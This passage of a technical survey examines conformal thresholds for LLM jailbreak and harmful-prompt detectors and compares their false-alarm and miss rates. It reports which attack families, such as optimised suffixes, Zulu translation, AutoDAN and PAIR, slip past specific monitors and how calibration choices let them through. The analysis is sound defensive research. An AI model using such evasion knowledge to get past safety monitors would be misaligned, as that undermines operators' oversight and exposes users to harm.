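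Suppose r of the prompts have a record that good. They play r(r − 1)/2 matches among themselves, and at least one player fails to win each match. Together they can have at most r(k − 1) such failures, so r is at most 2k − 1. The new prompt is therefore one of the r with probability at most (2k − 1)/(n + 1), which is less than 2α.

The doubling disappears for the smallest sets. With 19 to 38 benign prompts and a 5% target, k is 1, and only one prompt can score higher than every other in the pairwise comparisons. The false-positive rate is then at most 1/(n + 1), as with full conformal prediction. With 99 prompts, k is 5 and the limit is 9%. The jackknife+ can also catch more. In the example, it flags the new prompt at 45 because, with the stored prompt at 40 left out, the new prompt is 12 away from its nearest neighbour, while the prompt at 40 is only 7 away from its own.

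Cross-conformal prediction saves computation by dividing the prompts into K groups and leaving out one group at a time, but its guarantee is weak for small sets. The jackknife-minmax restores the limit of α by giving the new prompt the lowest of its n leave-one-out scores, but Barber and colleagues find it generally too cautious. The table applies their results to a detector with 40 benign prompts and a 5% target.

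| Method | Proven limit on the false-positive rate | Detectors to build |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the references on themselves | none | 1 |
| Even split | 5% | 1 |
| Jackknife | none in general | 41 |
| Jackknife+ | 10% | 40 |
| Jackknife-minmax | 5% | 40 |
| Cross-conformal, 5 groups | 24.6% | 5 |
| Full conformal | 5% | 41 for every new prompt |

These are worst cases. Barber and colleagues usually observed jackknife+ error rates close to α, although they also proved that no general guarantee better than 2α is possible.

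Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, measured how many fewer anomalies a detector finds when some of the data is set aside for calibration. They trained detectors on normal cases only and tried to keep the false discovery rate, the share of flagged cases that are normal, below 10%. With a nearest-neighbour detector on a data set of 223 cases, the split version found 7% of the anomalies and the jackknife+ found 60%. On three other sets of 351 to 683 cases, the jackknife+ raised detection from 1% to 28%, from 38% to 77% and from 35% to 77%. It kept the false discovery rate between 6% and 9% on all four sets. The gains were usually much smaller on sets with thousands of cases.

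An operator who judges prompts one by one might gain less than this. The experiment tested cases in batches with a correction that requires very small p-values, so the coarse p-values from splitting the data were especially harmful. Hennhöfer and Preisach also claim no finite-sample guarantee for their reuse methods. The tournament argument limits the false-positive rate of their jackknife+ for a single case, but not the false discovery rate in a batch. One of their simpler variants, which resamples the data and scores new cases with the detector built from all of it, had a false discovery rate of 19% on one data set.

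### Borrowing from related tasks

Even if all n examples can be used both to build the detector and to calibrate it, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 15 benign prompts that is 6.25%, so an operator who wants a 5% error rate has to accept a higher one or add other data.

*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that learns from similar tasks with plenty of data. For example, a vendor might run the same detector for many customers. The vendor trains a model to predict, from a handful of a customer's scores, the threshold that 95% of that customer's benign prompts would score below. The vendor then checks these predictions on further customers and adds a correction so that the average error rate meets the target. A 5% target requires at least 19 of these further customers, so the minimum applies to customers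 instead of prompts.

In their image test, with 16 examples per class and ten possible classes, ordinary conformal prediction at 95% coverage returned all ten labels every time. The new method returned 3.8 labels on average, and the correct label was among them 95% of the time. It had similar success with relations between entities in sentences and with chemical properties.

The guarantee holds only if tasks are exchangeable, so a new customer must resemble a random draw from the same population as the others. Even then, the 5% is an average over customers, and a customer with unusual traffic may have a far higher rate.

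*Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) keeps the guarantee for each task. The method uses the other tasks only to tune the model's settings, then calibrates on the new task's own examples with a cautious form of cross-validation. The guarantee therefore holds even if the other tasks are a poor match, though the predictions can become less precise. The limit of 1/(n + 1) still applies, so this method wouldn't help the operator with 15 prompts reach 5%.

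Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, reuse data within batches of language-model answers to filter out hallucinations. They score each answer against the rest of its batch and pool the results. Their guarantee assumes that the batches are exchangeable, and by their formula, a 5% error rate requires at least 20 batches.

### Synthetic and unlabelled prompts

A language model can write thousands of benign prompts, but they may not resemble what users send. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) limits how much any mismatch can affect the error rate. Its method matches the real scores to the synthetic ones by rank, within bounds that depend only on the numbers of examples and the chosen settings.

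Their main image experiment used 15 real and 1,000 generated images with a 5% target. Applied to a prompt detector with the same numbers, the formula flags a prompt if it scores higher than all 15 real benign prompts and about 95% of the synthetic ones. The first condition alone keeps the false-positive rate to at most 1/16, or 6.25%, on average, however bad the synthetic prompts are. If the synthetic prompts match real traffic perfectly, the average falls to about 3.5%, and hardly any calibration set gives a rate much above 5%. Without synthetic prompts, flagging everything that scores higher than all 15 real ones would give a rate above 5% for 46% of calibration sets.

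*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to almost any statistical test. The user chooses an extra tolerance ε. The detector flags a prompt if the real data alone justify flagging it at level α, or if the real and borrowed data together justify it at α and the real data alone justify it at α + ε. The error rate never exceeds α + ε, whatever the quality of the borrowed data. With 15 real prompts and a 5% target, ε must be at least 1.25 percentage points to have any effect.

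Both safeguards still require real calibration prompts that are exchangeable with future traffic. The safeguards matter because poor synthetic data can be hard to recognise. Bashari and colleagues found generated pictures of Siberian huskies convincing, but calibrating on those pictures alone gave 60% coverage instead of the target 95%.

They also tested unlabelled data from space-shuttle readings, card payments and network connections. Each task had a small set of known normal cases and a larger set containing some outliers. They removed the 2.5% of the larger set that looked most suspicious. Error rates were close to the target. On the shuttle data, the only set for which they plot detection in the main text, the method found nearly as many outliers as one given all the labels. Neither the tests of synthetic or unlabelled data in these two papers nor those of Fisch and colleagues involved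 harmful prompts.

A service that is already running has a large supply of unlabelled prompts, and if attacks are rare it may not need such a safeguard. Suppose 0.1% of traffic is harmful and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of all prompts. If the detector catches 80% of the harmful prompts, they account for 0.08 percentage points of that 1%, and the false-positive rate is about 0.92%. As long as the detector flags harmful prompts at least as often as benign ones, the harmful prompts in the sample cannot raise the false-positive rate above 1%. The operator can then keep all the labelled prompts for the reference set.

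This works less well for a policy that forbids something common. If 5% of traffic breaks the rules, a threshold that flags 1% of all prompts catches at most a fifth of the violations. The method also needs existing traffic, so a service that hasn't launched yet can't use its own.

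## Do the promised false-alarm rates hold in tests, and what is caught at them?

Conformal thresholds have kept false-alarm rates close to their targets in tests where the calibration examples and later traffic came from the same source. Thresholds set on curated prompts have done much worse on real users' prompts, and some detectors flagged five or six times as many benign prompts as intended. Recalibrating on real traffic largely corrected this, but detectors then missed nearly all attacks from some families.

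### When calibration and test data match

Bista and colleagues tested conformal thresholds using a corpus of 39,935 public emails. Their classifiers detect phishing and spam rather than harmful prompts, but the threshold works the same way. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target false-positive rate of 1%, then tested on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted ones. One classifier was BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the corpus. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for the probability that an email was phishing.

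The tests compared the conformal rule with three common alternatives, each of which uses a separate validation set. The simplest sets the threshold at the raw score that meets the 1% target on that set. Temperature scaling first divides the classifier's log-odds by a fitted constant. Isotonic regression first passes the scores through a fitted step function that never decreases.

| Classifier | Method | False-positive rate | Unwanted emails caught |
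|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Raw threshold or temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Any of the three alternatives | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Any of the three alternatives | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The three alternatives gave identical results for Claude because it returned only 11 different scores. Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can separate emails with the same score, so the operator has only a few false-positive rates to choose from. When scores tie, the conformal rule errs toward flagging too few emails. The other methods probably flagged a whole group of tied emails, since a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails is too large for chance to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 4%.

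GPT-4o returned only ten different scores, so its false-positive rate jumped straight from 0.1% to 1.5%. The conformal rule had to take the lower rate, which left most of the permitted false positives unused and lowered detection by 32 percentage points. Bista and colleagues would reject this classifier for a 1% target. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0%, but a random number then influenced 17.2% of the decisions, so the same email could pass one day and be flagged the next.

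They also recalibrated BERT on smaller samples of the 2,000 legitimate emails. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for 100 emails, 0.3 for 500 and 0.2 for 1,000. These figures understate the variation an operator should expect, because large samples from the same 2,000 emails overlap. For independent emails, the beta distribution gives a standard deviation of about 1.0 point with 100 emails and 0.3 with 1,000. Detection fell little, averaging 98.8% even with 100 emails, but only because BERT separated the two classes in this corpus almost perfectly.

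Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report similarly close agreement on matched data for a harmful-prompt detector in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. The detector inserts a short learned sequence near the start of the input to Llama-3.1-8B and measures the model's attention to it. They set the threshold on half of 774 safe prompts and checked it on the other half. The false-alarm rate was 5.7% for a 5% target and 11.1% for a 10% target, and both differences are well within chance for samples of 387.

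### How far can a change in traffic move the rate?

False-positive rates matched the promised rates less closely when Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on those from another. BERT's rate on the SpamAssassin collection was 1.1% with a threshold from the same collection and 2.1% with one from the Enron collection. GPT-4o's rate on Enron emails rose from 0.1% to 1.7% when the threshold came from SpamAssassin instead of Enron, while Claude's rates did not change in either direction. With so few possible scores, a change in the source of emails can leave the false-positive rate unchanged or move the threshold past a whole group of tied emails.

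A general bound covers all such changes. It uses the total variation distance between the old and new benign traffic, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of prompts. If this distance is ε, then

false-positive rate on the new traffic ≤ α + ε

The proof uses the fact that, for any given threshold, the prompts the detector flags form a set whose probability can differ by at most ε between the old and the new traffic. The conformal guarantee limits that probability under the old traffic to α on average over calibration sets, so the average under the new traffic is at most α + ε.

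Suppose a service opens to hospitals, and 5% of its benign prompts now concern drug overdoses, which never came up before. The rest of the traffic stays the same, so ε is 5%. If the detector had a false-positive rate of 1% and flags all the new prompts, the rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%, just under the bound of 6%. If it flags none of them, the rate falls to 0.95%, but the bound is still 6% because ε doesn't depend on how the detector scores the new prompts.

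| Distance between old and new traffic (ε) | Limit for a 0.1% target | Limit for a 1% target | Limit for a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 20.1% | 21% | 25% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 51% | 55% |

Distances of 50% or more are easy to reach with text. If a classifier can tell old benign prompts from new ones with accuracy a, given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 75% means a distance of at least 50%. Bista and colleagues could identify the source of an email in their corpus with 97.7% accuracy. If that accuracy held for equal numbers of legitimate emails from two sources, the distance would be at least 95.4%, and the bound on the false-alarm rate for a 1% target would be at least 96.4%. The highest false-alarm rate they report after a change of source was 2.1%.

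The bound is therefore true but of little practical use. An operator also can't compute it without a sample of the new benign traffic, and such a sample could serve directly to set a new threshold. (A later section covers reweighting, which tries to correct the old calibration set instead.)

A change in traffic can also make the threshold too strict. Luo and colleagues calibrated their detector on 500 safe prompts for a 1% false-positive rate and measured 1.2% on matched data. They then tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection in which both harmful and harmless requests use the phrasing of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The false-positive rate fell to 0.2%, so monitoring that rate alone would not have revealed a problem. But the detector caught only 3% of the harmful prompts, while a threshold suited to the new traffic would have caught 25%.

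### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts keep their false-positive rate on real users' prompts. They ran five detectors on four open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B). For each detector and model, they scored 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. They then applied that threshold to benign prompts from real users, 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat.

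The detector they studied most closely is Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, report that it catches 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 at a false-positive rate of 5%. At each layer of the model, MTK finds the k benign references nearest to the new prompt and averages their ranks by distance among all the references, benign and harmful. Suppose k is 3, and the three nearest benign references have zero, one and four harmful ones closer to the prompt than they are. Their ranks are 1, 3 and 7, so the layer's value is 11/3, or about 3.67. An anomaly detector called an isolation forest then flags prompts whose sequence of values across layers looks unusual for a benign prompt.

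GradSafe compares gradients, as described earlier. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's hidden states align with a direction associated with refusals. The linear probe is a logistic regression on hidden states, trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts. The fifth detector flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, and uses no labelled references. The table gives the share of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged with its Dolly threshold.

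| Detector (5% target) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A service with 999,000 benign prompts would get about 272,000 false alarms at MTK's rate on Mistral, instead of the 50,000 expected at 5%. The WildChat results were similar, with 19 of the 20 combinations above the target. Removing WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak phrases made little difference.

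With only 200 calibration prompts, chance can raise the false-positive rate, but not by this much. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, the measured rate would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are higher. The thresholds worked as expected on fresh Dolly prompts, where MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%.

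MTK thresholds calibrated on ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly set gave lower false-positive rates on real users' prompts than the Dolly thresholds did. The excess false positives therefore came from the kind of prompts in the Dolly set, not its size. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

The reference set is part of the explanation. MTK's 800 benign references include 300 Dolly prompts, and the linear probe trains on the same references. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the calibration set, but the Dolly prompts left in it still resemble those in the reference set, so they look unusually safe and pull the threshold down. An operator who splits one curated collection into references and calibration prompts would create the same problem. This overlap can't be the whole explanation,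 because the perplexity detector has no references and also exceeded its target on all four models.

For MTK on Mistral, the same threshold flagged about 5% of Dolly prompts and 27% of ToxicChat prompts, which implies a total variation distance of at least roughly 22 percentage points between the two kinds of traffic.

### What gets through at the correct rate

MTK's high detection rates depended on a threshold that also flagged far too many ordinary users. Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought its false-positive rates to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it then detected fewer attacks. Average detection over twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. After recalibration, it was 60.8% on Mistral and 55.4% on Vicuna.

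Detection varies widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. In the next table, SAA adds an optimised suffix to a harmful request, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves a template to wrap around it, DrAttack breaks it into harmless-looking parts, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite it until it works. Each cell gives the share of attacks that MTK caught at the recalibrated 5% threshold, followed by the AUROC, which measures ranking quality.

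| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| Zulu | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| DrAttack | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
| PAIR | 76.8% (0.936) | 82.8% (0.956) | 90.6% (0.977) | 72.6% (0.939) |

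On Llama-3, MTK ranks SAA prompts above benign ones 91.8% of the time (an AUROC of 0.918) but catches almost none of them. This could happen, for example, if every SAA prompt had the same score, higher than 91.8% of benign prompts. The other 8.2% of benign prompts would score higher, so a threshold that only 5% of benign prompts exceed would miss every attack.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection of the SAA family of attacks on Llama-2 rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Even with 200 calibration prompts, the deployed false-positive rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across random draws of those prompts. So if two operators use the same detector and target rate, one could catch nearly all of these attacks and the other hardly any.

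The SAA prompts in MTK's published data all make the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a larger set from 850 different requests. They reused the SAA suffix without optimising it again for them. MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests, so the suffix hid requests that MTK could otherwise recognise.

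At a 1% target, detection falls much further. The ranges below run across the four models, and each figure averages over the twelve families.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at a 5% target | Caught at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
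| Perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

The perplexity detector has the worst average ranking, barely better than chance, yet it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the 1% target. No other detector caught more than 9.8% of them on any model. SAA's optimised suffixes are improbable text, which gives them high perplexity, while fluent attacks score much like ordinary prompts. Adding a second detector could help catch the fluent attacks, but the two would have to share the permitted false positives.

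These detection rates count attack prompts, whether or not the attack would have worked. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 of the many model replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and found that only three contained help someone could act on.

To compare detection of successful and failed attacks, Luo and colleagues wrapped each of 100 harmful requests in one of five jailbreak templates and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's replies. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled 27 of the attacks successful. At the threshold with a nominal 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 31 of the 73 failed attacks (42.5%) but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%).

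This may be because a wrapper that weakens the model's internal signs of harm both makes the prompt look safer to the detector and makes the model more willing to answer, though Luo and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. The detector still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking with the same number of false positives. At a 1% target, however, it stopped nothing because the threshold was above every score in this test. These figures come from only 27 successful attacks, but the detector also ranked successful attacks below failed ones in tests with several stronger attack methods.

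### Changing the reference examples

Changing the reference set can change which attacks a detector catches even when the false-positive rate stays on target. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference set several times and recalibrated after each draw, keeping the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings fixed. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across the draws. They caution that differences between reference sets were not consistently larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts.

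Published results may reflect a favourable random seed. MTK's released code fixes a seed for each model, which determines the reference set, the test prompts and the forest. Tehabsim and colleagues compared each of these seeds with about 50 others. The released seed ranked second by average AUROC on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. For SAA on Mistral, it gave 100% detection, compared with a median of 30.3% across the 50 seeds. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the developers picked the seeds.

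To find out whether particular references cause such differences, they replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with SAA-style prompts, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They recalibrated to a 5% false-positive rate after every change and averaged the results over three reference sets.

| Model | SAA caught: original | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-style | Other families: original | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-style |
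|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

With the new references, detection of SAA rose from almost zero to 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, while detection of the other eleven families fell by about seven points. On Llama-2, SAA detection rose about two thirds as much, and detection of the other families did not fall compared with the control. On Mistral, SAA detection fell slightly and detection of the other families collapsed.

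Adding examples of an attack to the reference set could make MTK worse at catching that attack, because MTK flags prompts that look unusual, and being close to harmful references is only one way to look unusual. On the two Llama models and Vicuna, SAA prompts have fewer harmful references among their neighbours than benign prompts do. Adding references also changes the ranks of benign prompts, which changes both what counts as normal for the forest and the threshold.

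Even three faulty reference prompts can affect AUROC. Some entries in the pool of harmful references were formatting errors, and three of them ended up in MTK's set for Llama-2. Across 50 draws, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of these errors in the set (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the errors with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC, although the errors had little to do with the poor detection at the 5% threshold. A few bad examples could do more harm in a detector with a much smaller reference set, such as kNNGuard, because each prompt has a larger share of the vote. This experiment did not include kNNGuard.

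Leaving out harmful references doesn't solve the problem, at least for the simplest kind of score. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested a detector that averages the embeddings of known safe responses and scores a new response by its similarity to that average. Safe examples alone can't show whether unsafe responses will score lower. For example, if safe responses have an average similarity of 0.6, unsafe ones might average 0.5, but they might also average 0.7, in which case the detector would tend to rate them as safer.

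Unlike the others, Kadadekar's study scores the model's responses instead of the users' prompts, and its threshold limits the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe responses that pass. On two collections with human labels, scoring by the safe average gave an AUROC between 0.457 and 0.545 across four embedding models, close to guessing. On one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, response length alone ranked responses better. Scoring by the difference between the safe and unsafe averages raised the AUROC to between 0.588 and 0.738.

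The promised error rate held with both scores. With a 5% target, between 3.4% and 7.0% of unsafe test responses passed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the detector based on the safe average accepted only 3.9% to 6.1% of safe responses, about the same share as of unsafe ones. Adding the unsafe average raised this to between 15.3% and 26.3%, so the detector still rejected about 74% to 85% of safe responses.

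Computing the unsafe average from 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses, depending on the data, recovered most of the improvement, though even 80 is more than some detectors store. Substituting an unlabelled sample worked much less well when only 5% of it was unsafe, with AUROCs between 0.460 and 0.563. Ordinary traffic is a good source of calibration prompts, but it contains too few attacks for an operator to determine which direction the score should treat as harmful.

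### Which harmless prompts should set the threshold?

Two detectors with the same false-positive rate may flag very different harmless prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, show how much this can affect a comparison. They treat a language model's own refusals as a detector, since a model refuses some harmful prompts and, by mistake, some harmless ones. For each of 15 models, they set the threshold of every other detector so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts each detector caught.

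Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate is fairer, because any detector can catch more by flagging more. But the threshold comes from the test prompts themselves, so this isn't a conformal test. The false-positive rate is guaranteed to match on those prompts and might not hold on later traffic.

The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, most of them reworded to look like the opposite kind. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. Latent Guard, a detector built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, compares a prompt's hidden states with the average of each group. Using the hidden states at the end of the user's instruction, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the typical model refused. A classifier based only on which words occur caught 24%, although it was trained on 2,000 examples of each kind.

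Latent Guard did better, at 44%, when it read the hidden states just before the model began its reply, but by then its score largely followed the model's decision about whether to refuse. Such a detector can pick up a tendency to refuse even when the model doesn't refuse outright. It is a poor independent check, however, because a prompt that gets the model to answer tends to lower the score as well. Llama Guard 3, a separate model, caught 40%. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which missed some refusals worded differently, so the 32% figure for the models' own refusals is probably too low.

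The harmless prompts were mainly ordinary requests with alarming words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination", and innocent questions inside a jailbreak template. The comparison changed completely depending on which kind of prompt set the threshold. Mishra and colleagues tested a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class, again reading at the end of the instruction.

| Harmless prompts that set the threshold | Harmful prompts caught, compared with the model's refusals |
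|---|---|
| Both kinds | 2.0 points fewer |
| Jailbreak-style only | 7.9 points fewer |
| Alarming words only | 47.1 points more |

At the threshold in the last row, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the models refused 4% of them. The probe's training data had included many harmless prompts with alarming words, so it had learned not to flag those. An operator who calibrated only on prompts with alarming words would get a low threshold, a high detection rate and many false alarms from users who write in the jailbreak style.

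Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* examined five production classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from collections designed to provoke false alarms. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of these paraphrases. A conformal threshold, which relies on the assumption that paraphrases of a harmless prompt are exchangeable, narrowed the range to between 11% and 23%.

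Detection on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%, but the other four caught only 10–14%, so they flagged harmful requests about as rarely as difficult harmless ones. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2025) reports the same trade-off in detectors of machine-written text, where applying a conformal threshold directly also greatly reduced detection.

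## Can the rate of missed attacks be guaranteed as well?

An operator can bound the miss rate by calibrating on known attacks instead of benign prompts. The bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as the known ones, and it is loose when there are only tens of known attacks. A detector that catches 20 attacks out of 20 may still miss about 14% of attacks from the same source.

### Calibrating on attacks

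The operator scores m attacks that weren't used to build the detector. Let j be β(m + 1), rounded down. The detector flags every prompt that scores at least as high as the jth-lowest attack. By the same argument as for benign prompts, a new attack that is exchangeable with the others has at most a j/(m + 1) chance of getting through, which is at most β.

With 19 attacks and a 5% target, j is 1, so the detector flags everything that looks at least as suspicious as the least suspicious known attack. With 18 attacks, j is 0 and the detector has to flag every prompt. If there are too few benign calibration prompts, the detector instead flags nothing.

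In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use this rule for systems that warn drivers of danger. Because the rule ignores safe examples, the guarantee doesn't depend on how common danger is. They deleted safe examples from the calibration data to make dangerous ones more common, and the miss rate stayed within its limit.

Exchangeability is much harder to justify for attacks than for benign prompts. An operator can sample benign prompts from current traffic, but known attacks usually come from published benchmarks, hired testers or past incidents. Suppose 90% of the collected attacks belong to a family of which the detector misses 1%, and the other 10% to a family of which it misses 41%. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. If the next attackers use only the second family, the miss rate is 41%, although neither the detector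 nor its threshold has changed. (A later section covers attackers who make such a switch on purpose.)

Near-copies also add little evidence, because a detector tends to catch either all or none of 20 attacks that share one suffix.

### What do 20 catches out of 20 prove?

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold catches all m attacks in a test. If its true miss rate were x, the probability of this result would be (1 − x)ᵐ. Setting that probability equal to δ gives an upper limit on the miss rate with confidence 1 − δ, by the same formula as for false positives:

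x = 1 − δ^(1/m)

For 20 attacks and 95% confidence, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%.

As with benign prompts, the bound holds even when the operator sets the threshold at the most extreme calibration score. For attacks, this is the lowest of the 20 scores, so the detector necessarily catches all 20 calibration attacks.

If the detector misses k of the m attacks at a fixed threshold, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the miss rate at which the binomial probability of k or fewer misses equals δ. With 20 attacks, one miss instead of none raises the bound from 13.9% to 21.6%.

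Testing several detectors on the same attacks also weakens the bound. A detector with a miss rate of 13.9% has a 5% chance of catching all 20. If an operator tests ten such detectors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 20 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of detectors, and it doesn't require independence. For ten detectors and 20 attacks, the bound rises from 13.9% to 1 − 0.005^(1/20), or 23.3%.

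| Attacks tested (m) | One detector, no misses | One detector, one miss | Best of ten detectors, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Ten reference sets, ten random seeds or ten choices of layers count as ten candidates if the operator compares them on the calibration attacks. The operator can avoid the correction by choosing among them using attacks not used for calibration.

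### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the conformal rule from yes-or-no errors to any loss between 0 and 1, provided the loss never falls as the threshold rises and the detector becomes more permissive.

1. For each possible threshold, compute the loss on each of the n calibration examples.
2. Add up the n losses, add 1 for the worst possible loss on the new example, and divide by n + 1.
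3. Use the highest threshold at which the result is at most the target.

To control misses, the operator calibrates on attacks alone and sets the loss to 1 for an attack that passes and 0 for one that the detector flags. With 99 attacks and a 5% target, the threshold may let through at most four, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. This is the same threshold as before. The operator can also grade the losses, for example 1 for a request for weapon instructions that passes and 0.2 for an insult. The bound then limits the average loss.

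The proof compares the real threshold with the one an operator would choose if they could also see the new example's loss. The operator would pick the highest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most the target. That threshold doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so each of them, including the new one, has the same expected loss, which is at most the target. The real procedure uses the largest possible loss for the new example, so its threshold is never higher than the operator's, and the new example's actual loss is never greater.

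In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. A second model repeatedly estimates the probability that the answer is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a limit. A miss is an unsafe answer that never triggers an alarm. To control misses, they calibrate the limit on unsafe answers only. One version bounds the average miss rate over calibration sets, and a stricter version bounds the miss rate for the limit in use, with a chosen probability.

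Schirmer and colleagues tested whether they could control the miss rate only on mathematics, where "unsafe" meant a wrong solution. The miss rate stayed close to or below its target for solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. But at low miss targets, the monitor flagged many correct solutions, especially Claude's. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions, though that alone wouldn't raise the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct solutions that are flagged. Claude's errors may be harder to spot, and having fewer of them to calibrate on may also make the limit more cautious.

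### Learn-then-Test

Conformal risk control requires losses that move in one direction as the threshold changes. Learn-then-Test does not, so it can be used to choose among detectors that have no natural order. It also gives a calibration-conditional guarantee.

1. Fix a list of N candidates before looking at the calibration attacks.
2. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its miss rate is above β.
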